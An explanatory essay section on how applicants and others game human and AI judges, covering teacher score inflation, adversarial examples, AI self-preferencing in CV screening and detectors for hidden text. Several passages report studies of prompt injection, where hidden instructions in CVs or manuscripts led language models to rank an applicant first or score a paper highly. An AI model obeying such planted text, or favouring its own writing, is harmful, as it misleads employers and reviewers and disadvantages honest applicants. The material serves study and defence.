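Testing a human judge is expensive. In the caption experiment, each graduate student cost about 2,160 dollars and took 54 hours on average. ChatGPT graded the same captions for 11.67 dollars, about 1/185 of the price, plus a day of programming. Someone who wanted to learn what the judge liked could test far more drafts on the model, and could resubmit the same caption dozens of times with one word changed without raising suspicion. An employer can limit the number of applications, but if it uses a public model, applicants can practise on it at home.

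Human judges also differ from one another. Two of the three graduate students gave higher grades to the workers who expected ChatGPT, and the third did not. Suppose a job is worth 90 to an applicant, and one of the company's three interviewers cares about leadership, one about technical knowledge and one about volunteering. Preparing a convincing false story about any one of these costs 40. An applicant who knows which interviewer they will meet gains 50 by preparing the right story. If the applicant doesn't know and each interviewer is equally likely, one story is worth 30 on average, less than it costs. Preparing all three costs 120, more than the job is worth.

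This protection can hurt honest applicants, because someone who is strong only in technical knowledge has a one-in-three chance of meeting the interviewer who values it. The company could also get the same protection from software by choosing at random among three scoring rules, so the advantage isn't unique to people. Using three interviewers protects the company much less if they all respond to the same thing, such as a confident manner.

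Perhaps the best argument for human judgement is that people can use context. An interviewer who doubts a story can ask who else worked on the project and what went wrong. The raters who suspected that applicants facing the unexplained AI made more things up could compare each interview with a writing sample. But a language model can also ask follow-up questions or compare an interview with a writing sample. The facial-expression software did neither, so its failure doesn't show that a language model would fail in the same way.

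### Charm, favouritism and bribery

Discretion lets a judge consider things a formula would miss, including things that should not count. Peck and Levashina combined 18 articles on impression management and found that it had a stronger effect on interview ratings when the person the applicant was trying to impress also gave the rating than when an observer did. Follow-up questions may help an interviewer catch a lie, but they also give the applicant more time to charm the interviewer.

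Limiting interviewers' discretion may make impression management less effective. An earlier analysis of structured interviews, where interviewers ask every applicant the same questions and score the answers in a set way, found a correlation of 0.26 between self-promotion and ratings. That is well below the 0.47 for impression management in interviews generally, although the two analyses measured different sets of tactics.

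A human assessor who wants to help someone may bend the result without being deceived. In New York, pupils had to pass the Regents exams to finish high school, and until 2012 teachers at their own school marked the papers. A score of 65 out of 100 counted towards the standard diploma, while 55 was enough for a lesser one. Teachers had some discretion because the exams included essays and other open questions. Pupils were 14 times as likely to get 65 as 64 in history, and five times as likely in English, according to Stanford Graduate School of Education.

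Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, estimated that between 2004 and 2010 teachers inflated more than 40 percent of the scores that would have fallen just below thresholds such as 65, or about 6 percent of all exams in the main subjects. The pupils couldn't have aimed for exactly 65, because only the graders had the charts that converted marks into final scores.

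The clustering was partly due to a rule that teachers had to mark maths and science exams again if the score was between 60 and 64. Under this rule, even honest teachers would have corrected more mistakes that wrongly failed pupils than mistakes that wrongly passed them. But scores also clustered at the thresholds in subjects where the rule did not apply. When the state ended the second marking in 2011, manipulation fell by about 80 percent. In 2012, the state had teachers from other schools mark the exams at central locations, and the manipulation disappeared.

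The teachers seem to have acted mostly out of kindness. Dee and colleagues found that school targets and performance pay could not explain the pattern, which also existed before the main accountability systems. The share of inflated scores among pupils near a threshold ranged from 24 percent at a school with relatively little manipulation to almost 60 percent at a school with a lot. Whether a pupil passed therefore depended partly on who marked the exam. Black and Hispanic pupils benefited more often, almost entirely because more of them scored near the thresholds.

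Inflating a pupil's score out of kindness made the pupil about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate, but about 10 points less likely to meet the requirements for a more advanced diploma. Some pupils may have moved on without learning the basics they needed for harder courses.

New York kept human grading but stopped the manipulation by assigning the exams to graders who didn't know the pupils and had less reason to help them. Using a formula instead of human judgement doesn't prevent manipulation if people with a stake in the result still control the inputs. Colombian officials altered the answers used to calculate families' poverty scores, and loan officers at a European bank changed applicants' recorded debts until the computer approved the loan.

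Bribery requires someone who can change the result and is willing to sell the change. Some householders bribed window-tax assessors, although the rule left little to interpret. The people who run a model or enter its data can also be bribed. Using a machine therefore helps prevent bribery only if fewer people can change the result or their changes are easier to detect.

### What would a fair comparison require?

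The caption experiment comes closest to a fair test, because both judges graded the same captions by the same criteria. Longer captions gained twice as much from people as from ChatGPT. This might be because people are easier to impress with padding, or because the longer captions really were more detailed and accurate. To separate these explanations, researchers could add sentences with no new information to some captions and compare how much each judge's grades rise.

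People might also penalise things that a model ignores. Almog and colleagues cite research in which people evaluating applications to a charity marked down cover letters that seemed to come from ChatGPT, without being told to. Yet the caption graders gave higher grades to captions with pasted text. Perhaps people object to AI help only when they recognise it, or mind it more in a cover letter than in a caption. The ChatGPT model in the experiment was GPT-4o, from 2024, and newer models may grade differently.

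None of these experiments let people practise against both human and language-model judges and then measured how much worse each judge's decisions became. Researchers could recruit applicants whose ability they had already tested and give each the same number of practice attempts against either a human panel or a language model. This would show which judge is easier to mislead with the same amount of feedback. Researchers could instead give each applicant the same budget for practice. At the prices in the caption experiment, ten grades from a person cost as much as about 1,850 from ChatGPT, so the model might do well when applicants get equal attempts but badly when they get equal budgets.

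Many employers use both AI and human assessors. In one of Goergen and colleagues' studies, some participants expected an AI to assess them first and a person to make the final decision. They presented themselves as less analytical than participants who expected only an AI, but more analytical than those who expected only a person. The study did not test whether combining the two would lead to better decisions. If the AI screens out most applicants first, a person can still reject someone who fooled it but can't bring back an honest applicant it rejected.

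## What do machine learning and language models change?

A job applicant can now hide an instruction in a CV for the employer's software to recommend them, which would not have worked on a checklist. But most of the hidden text that researchers find in CVs lists skills and experience, and applicants were already hiding such lists in 2019 to get through keyword searches. Other ways of gaming AI are a similar mixture of old and new.

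### Tiny changes that flip a decision

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine learning model misjudges it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed the pixels of a panda photograph by amounts too small to see. The model's answer changed from panda, with 58 percent confidence, to gibbon, with 99 percent.

Small changes to many features can add up to a large change in a model's score, even if the model only does simple addition. Suppose a model has 1,000 features, gives each a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. The features vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01²), or about 0.32. If someone moves every feature by 0.1 in whichever direction raises the score, each change adds only 0.001, but together they add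 1, which takes an average case above 99.9 percent of others. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

A rule with ten features, each weighted 0.1, produces scores that vary just as much. But moving all ten features by 0.1 raises the score by only 0.1, which takes an average case to about the 62nd percentile.

A borrower can't alter a thousand facts about their finances the way anyone can alter every pixel of their own photograph. If the borrower controls ten of the 1,000 features, the same small changes add only 0.01 to the score. The features must also be consistent with each other, since a total must equal the sum of its parts.

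Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020) tested how much such constraints matter in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, using a major bank's system for assessing overdraft requests. Standard methods produced many altered applications that misled the model, but all of them broke some constraint and so could not have occurred in practice. When the researchers built the constraints into their search, they still found thousands that misled the model. After they trained the model on these examples, the attack failed. An application that obeys the constraints may still be too expensive for a real customer to achieve, so we can't infer from the number of examples how many people could have used one.

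Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) report in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* that their adapted attacks succeeded every time in fraud detection experiments. Such attacks usually test many versions of an input on the model, but a thief with a stolen card may get only a few attempts before the bank blocks the card.

Spammers added innocent words to get past the filters that Lowd and Meek tested in 2005. A trivial change can flip a decision even under a fixed rule, as when a New York pupil's exam score went from 64 to 65. With a short rule, this happens only to cases near the threshold, but a model with many features can misjudge a case far from it if someone can change enough of those features at once.

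### Text that acts as an instruction

An employer that screens CVs with a language model gives it an instruction, such as to rank the applicants, followed by the CVs. The model receives all of this as text, and may treat an instruction that an applicant wrote in a CV as the employer's and follow it. This is called prompt injection. A clerk who read "approve this applicant" in a CV would know that the employer hadn't written it.

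#### How many applicants try it?

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 CVs that the recruitment company hireEZ collected between 2019 and 2025. Their main detector looks for text that people can't see, for instance because it is tiny or the same colour as the page. A language model then judges whether the hidden text is an attempt to manipulate the screening. The detector flagged 2,030 CVs, about 1 percent.

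More than 90 percent of the flagged CVs contained hidden skills, experience or phrases from the job advertisement, but no instruction. Zhang and colleagues count this as prompt injection too, though it is closer to the keyword stuffing that search engines have dealt with for decades, or to lying if the applicant doesn't have the skills. Their percentages imply that only about 140 CVs, or one in 1,400, contained an instruction.

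In the collection with the longest history, between 0.6 and 0.8 percent of CVs contained hidden text from 2019 to 2023. The share rose to about 1.2 percent in 2024 and fell to 0.67 percent in the second half of 2025. The paper's summary describes a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, which matches the estimated number of such CVs, which grew because more people applied, but not their share.

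Zhang and colleagues describe 1 percent as a lower bound, which may be too confident. Their detector flagged 793 CVs in a subset of 62,029. Manual checks suggested that about 683 of these were real attempts, and a second detector found 41 that the first had missed, so the known total is about 724, slightly fewer than the first detector flagged. The researchers also found no hidden text in 100 CVs that neither detector had flagged, but a sample that small can't rule out that both detectors missed it in 2 or 3 percent of CVs.

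#### Does it work?

The hireEZ records don't show who got an interview. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, instead had two models rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job. In one test, all ten were equally qualified and one CV contained an added sentence. The average starting place was 5.5, so the largest possible average gain was 4.5 places. With DeepSeek-V3.2, a sentence of praise raised the applicant 4.2 places on average, and an instruction to rank the applicant first raised them 4.1. With GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, the gains were 0.6 and 2.4 places.

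In another test, five applicants had ten years of experience and five had five years. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the instruction raised a less experienced applicant by 6.5 places on average. If the model had otherwise ranked all the more experienced applicants first, the less experienced ones would have averaged eighth place, and the instruction would have moved one of them almost to the top. This result is stronger than the description in the paper's summary, that weaker candidates "occasionally" overtake better ones.

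The advantage shrank as more applicants added an instruction. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it almost disappeared when eight of ten equally qualified applicants did so. At the rates Zhang and colleagues found, however, an applicant who adds an instruction will usually be the only one in the pool to do so.

The experiment covers only one job and two short sentences, and real screening software may not give the model the whole CV. Many systems first sort a CV into fields such as skills and education. Zhang and colleagues think this sorting may discard a crude instruction but keep a hidden skill. That could explain why applicants prefer to hide keywords.

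#### Papers with a message for the reviewer

Researchers have also tried to influence peer review with hidden instructions. In June 2025, readers found several preprints with hidden text asking any language model to write a positive review, according to *Publish to Perish* (2025). In a simple test in that paper, one of these instructions had no clear effect because the model praised the manuscript even without it. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports that hidden instructions also failed when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism.

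In a much larger test, the result depended heavily on the model. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had 12 models review 898 papers from three machine-learning conferences, with and without a hidden instruction. They hid the instruction with a doctored font, which showed people a harmless notice where the software read the instruction. The table shows the results for papers that the model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, with the range across the three conferences.

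| Model | Version from | Low scores that rose | Low scores that reached 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 26–96% | 26–94% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | October 2025 | 9–13% | 0–8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | December 2025 | 73–74% | 63–69% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 7–13% | 0–5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 74–79% | 63–71% |

Some of the smaller increases may be noise, since a paper that scored low will sometimes score higher in a second review anyway. Gemini-3-Flash gave most papers at least 8 without any hidden instruction, so many authors had little to gain from adding one.

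The newest model in the table was among the easiest to manipulate. *INFUSE* (2026), a test of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), also found that newer or more capable models weren't consistently safer. Hidden instructions succeeded in 19.6 percent of attacked runs on average. The rate was 26.3 percent for GPT-5, 12.6 percent for the later GPT-5.4, and 8.4 percent for the small GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 still completed the user's own task in 94.3 percent of attacked runs, so a user might not notice the attack.

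Conferences can punish researchers who hide instructions for LLM reviewers in their papers. In September 2025, many conferences and publishers didn't explicitly treat this as misconduct, according to *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025). Li and colleagues report that the machine-learning conference ICLR now does.

#### How does this differ from keyword stuffing?

*Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) compares hidden instructions with the white text on white backgrounds that website owners once used to raise their search rankings. Both are hidden in the same way, but they affect the system differently. Repeating "apple" on a web page changes a feature that the ranking formula processes as usual, so the gain depends on how much weight the formula gives that word. An instruction can change the task itself, so its effect needn't depend on any weight.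 With GPT-4o-mini, for example, praise did not improve the ranking of less experienced applicants in the mixed group, while an instruction raised them by 2.6 places.

Prompt injection is therefore more like overwriting a score than buying books for the attic. Its closest older equivalent is probably SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a web form and a badly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by making the database treat everything in the form as data, but they have no equally reliable way to make a language model do the same.

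### When good applications cost almost nothing

A tailored cover letter used to be useful partly because it took work. Suppose such a letter raises a freelancer's expected earnings by 3 dollars. Writing it takes 2 dollars' worth of time for a skilled worker, who understands the job quickly, and 5 dollars' worth for a less skilled one. Only the skilled worker will write it, so the employer learns something from the letter even if its contents are unremarkable. Economists call such a letter a costly signal. If AI cuts the time to 10 cents' worth for both workers, both will send a letter and the employer can't use it to tell them apart.

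Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this change in 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs on Freelancer.com. They used a language model to score how closely each application responded to the job description, and counted near copies of a worker's other applications as not tailored. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, workers who spent longer on an application generally wrote a more tailored one. Employers valued a one standard deviation increase in tailoring as much as a bid 26 dollars lower, on jobs with budgets between 30 and 250 dollars.

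From late March 2024, the same difference was worth only about 15 dollars. Applications written with the site's own AI tool were more tailored when they took less time. The average number of applications per job had also risen from 29 to 63.

In the study's simulation, employers who could learn nothing from written applications hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Real employers still learned something from applications in 2024, so the actual change in hiring was probably smaller.

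*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same site around the launch of its AI tool in April 2023. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a callback fell by 52 percent. Workers whose earlier letters were less tailored improved them most. The language model GPT-4 had come out only a month before the site's tool, so the tool may not have caused the whole decline.

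Employers began to rely more on workers' reputation scores, which are based on past jobs and are harder to fake. The correlation between these scores and callbacks rose by 22 percent. This makes gaming harder but could shut out capable newcomers, just as a lender may reject a reliable person with no credit history. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or in the share of jobs completed. These results are consistent with the simulation, which mainly concerns who gets hired, but a large fall in workers' ability would probably have left more jobs unfinished.

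A worker who uses AI to write the letter isn't necessarily lying, and may be very good at the job. Using AI this way is gaming in the sense that it improves the letter without improving the worker. People could always pay someone to write for them, as college applicants pay for essay coaching, but AI has made this kind of help almost free. The tool on Freelancer.com came with a membership that cost $8.95 a month and allowed 100 applications.

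#### Do models prefer CVs written by AI?

Applicants may gain even more from AI when the employer uses it too. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 human-written CVs from before generative AI was common and had several models write their own versions. They asked the models to choose between versions of the same CV. Most models favoured their own version over the human original, even after the researchers accounted for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs.

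The models tested included GPT-4o, and newer ones may behave differently. Telling a model to ignore where a CV came from, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17 to 63 percent. Human recruiters can also favour applicants who write the way they do, but an applicant can't easily copy a recruiter's style without knowing the recruiter.

Two commercial recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, showed a similar preference in early 2026, when investigators tested them with invented candidates for Privacy International's *Humanless Resources*, published that July. The investigators had ChatGPT write CVs from the wording of the job advertisement, without naming any employer or university. Both platforms scored these CVs above human-written ones that included those details. Assembling a CV from the advertisement's phrases is much like keyword stuffing, except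 that the text reads well and doesn't need to be hidden. The test covered few candidates and jobs, so it can't establish how much a typical applicant would gain.

Privacy International also found that both platforms gave identical CVs different scores. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide whether an applicant was interviewed or rejected. This unpredictability makes it harder to learn what the software rewards, but it also means that applying repeatedly improves an applicant's chances. Suppose the same CV gets a random score between 60 and 80 each time, and the threshold is 75. A single application has a 25 percent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of four passes is 68 percent. The European loan officers who kept re-entering their customers' details had to change something to get a new rating, whereas an applicant here would only have to apply again.

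#### Asking a model what to change

People often respond badly to rules even when they can see them, as the experiment with college applications showed. Advice from a language model may help them respond better. In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings, including loans, hiring and law school admissions, and asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 how each person should divide their effort among features such as income, debt and open credit lines. The models had no access to the decision rule, yet in most settings their advice raised scores about as much as the theoretical best response to that rule. In two settings, GPT-5's advice raised scores more than the theoretical response, which is possible because the theory assumed that people would only approximate a complicated rule.

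If real people got equally good advice, secrecy would protect rules less than it does now. A model can presumably guess that lenders prefer lower debts because this preference is so widely written about. A lender with an unusual rule would be safer. The advice also raised people's true qualifications about as much as the theoretical response did, although the researchers decided in advance which features counted as real improvement. In the law school and income settings, they counted every feature that people could change, so no change could count as gaming. The simulated people followed the advice exactly, which real people may not do.

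### One model, many institutions

If many institutions use the same model, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture, a trick that works on one may work on all of them. Suppose finding a way past an employer's screening software takes 100 dollars' worth of effort, and getting past it is worth 30 dollars to an applicant. The effort isn't worthwhile if ten employers all use different software, but if they use the same software, it gets the applicant past all ten, which is worth 300 dollars in total.

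Monoculture, where employers all use the same model, also hurts honest people whom the model misjudges, because every employer rejects them. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that companies can make worse hires overall when they share an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method each would otherwise use.

American lenders have faced something similar for decades, since most of them can see much the same credit score. A borrower who piggybacked on a stranger's credit card in 2007 looked better to every lender that used that score. One advantage of a shared system is that its owner can fix a weakness for everyone at once. Fair Isaac tried this with FICO 08, although some lenders objected. A company that supplies a language model can also update it for all its customers. But borrowers can't run FICO's formula themselves, while applicants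 can often practise on the same model that an employer uses, or a closely related one.

The evidence is mixed on whether a trick that works on one model also works on others. In Li and colleagues' test, the hidden instruction raised about three-quarters of low scores with each of the three Gemini models but few with GPT-5.4. Institutions that buy different models from the same company may therefore share a weakness, while those with different suppliers may not. AI-written CVs probably work on more models, because most of the models that Xu and colleagues tested preferred their own CVs to human-written ones, and some of them had no consistent preference between their own and another model's.

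How much this matters in hiring depends on how many employers share a model, which is hard to find out. Talenteria's website mentions ChatGPT, for example, but Privacy International couldn't tell whether the platform relied on it entirely.

### Learned models as a defence

Machine learning can also make a rule harder to game by spreading its weight over many features. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, a person inflates their score by β²/c, where β is a feature's weight and c is how hard the feature is to change. If the rule uses one feature, with β and c both equal to 1, the inflation is 1. If it instead uses ten features that all measure the same quality, each with a weight of 0.1 and the same c, each feature adds 0.01 and the total inflation is 0.1.

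This works only if people have to change each feature separately. If one action moves all ten together with the effort of changing one, the inflation goes back up to 1. A language model that rewrites an entire CV comes close to this, because it can improve the grammar, tone and match with the advertisement at once. But it can't add years of completed jobs to a reputation score. A model with a thousand features taken from the applicant's own text may therefore be easier to game than a short rule based on records that other people keep.

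Training a model on data doesn't by itself spread the weight across many features. Lowd and Meek's more accurate spam filter still relied heavily on a few words.

Learned models can also be retrained, which helps at least for a while, as spam filters and fraud models show. Colombia's government took about six years to replace its poverty formula after officials learned how it worked. A company with reliable new data can refit a model in a day, but an employer may need months to find out whether the people it hired are good at their jobs.

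Some defences only need to detect the manipulation. General-purpose detectors did badly on the hireEZ CVs. Two found 7 percent or less of the hidden text, and a third found 87 percent but was wrong about more than 99 percent of the CVs it flagged. These detectors look for suspicious wording, and a hidden list of programming languages reads like any other part of a CV. Zhang and colleagues built two detectors that instead look for differences between what a person sees and what the software reads. Checking all of the nearly 200,000 CVs with the faster one cost about 20 dollars, and hireEZ now uses both.

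The faster detector checks the size and visibility of the text, so it would probably miss the doctored font in Li and colleagues' experiment, which looks normal on the page. The slower one compares a picture of each page with the extracted text and is more likely to catch it, but costs 134 times as much per CV. Both also make mistakes. In the subset of 62,029 CVs, the faster detector wrongly flagged about 110, often because of decorative text or fragments left over from file conversion. An employer that automatically rejected every flagged CV would turn those applicants away for something they probably didn't know was there.
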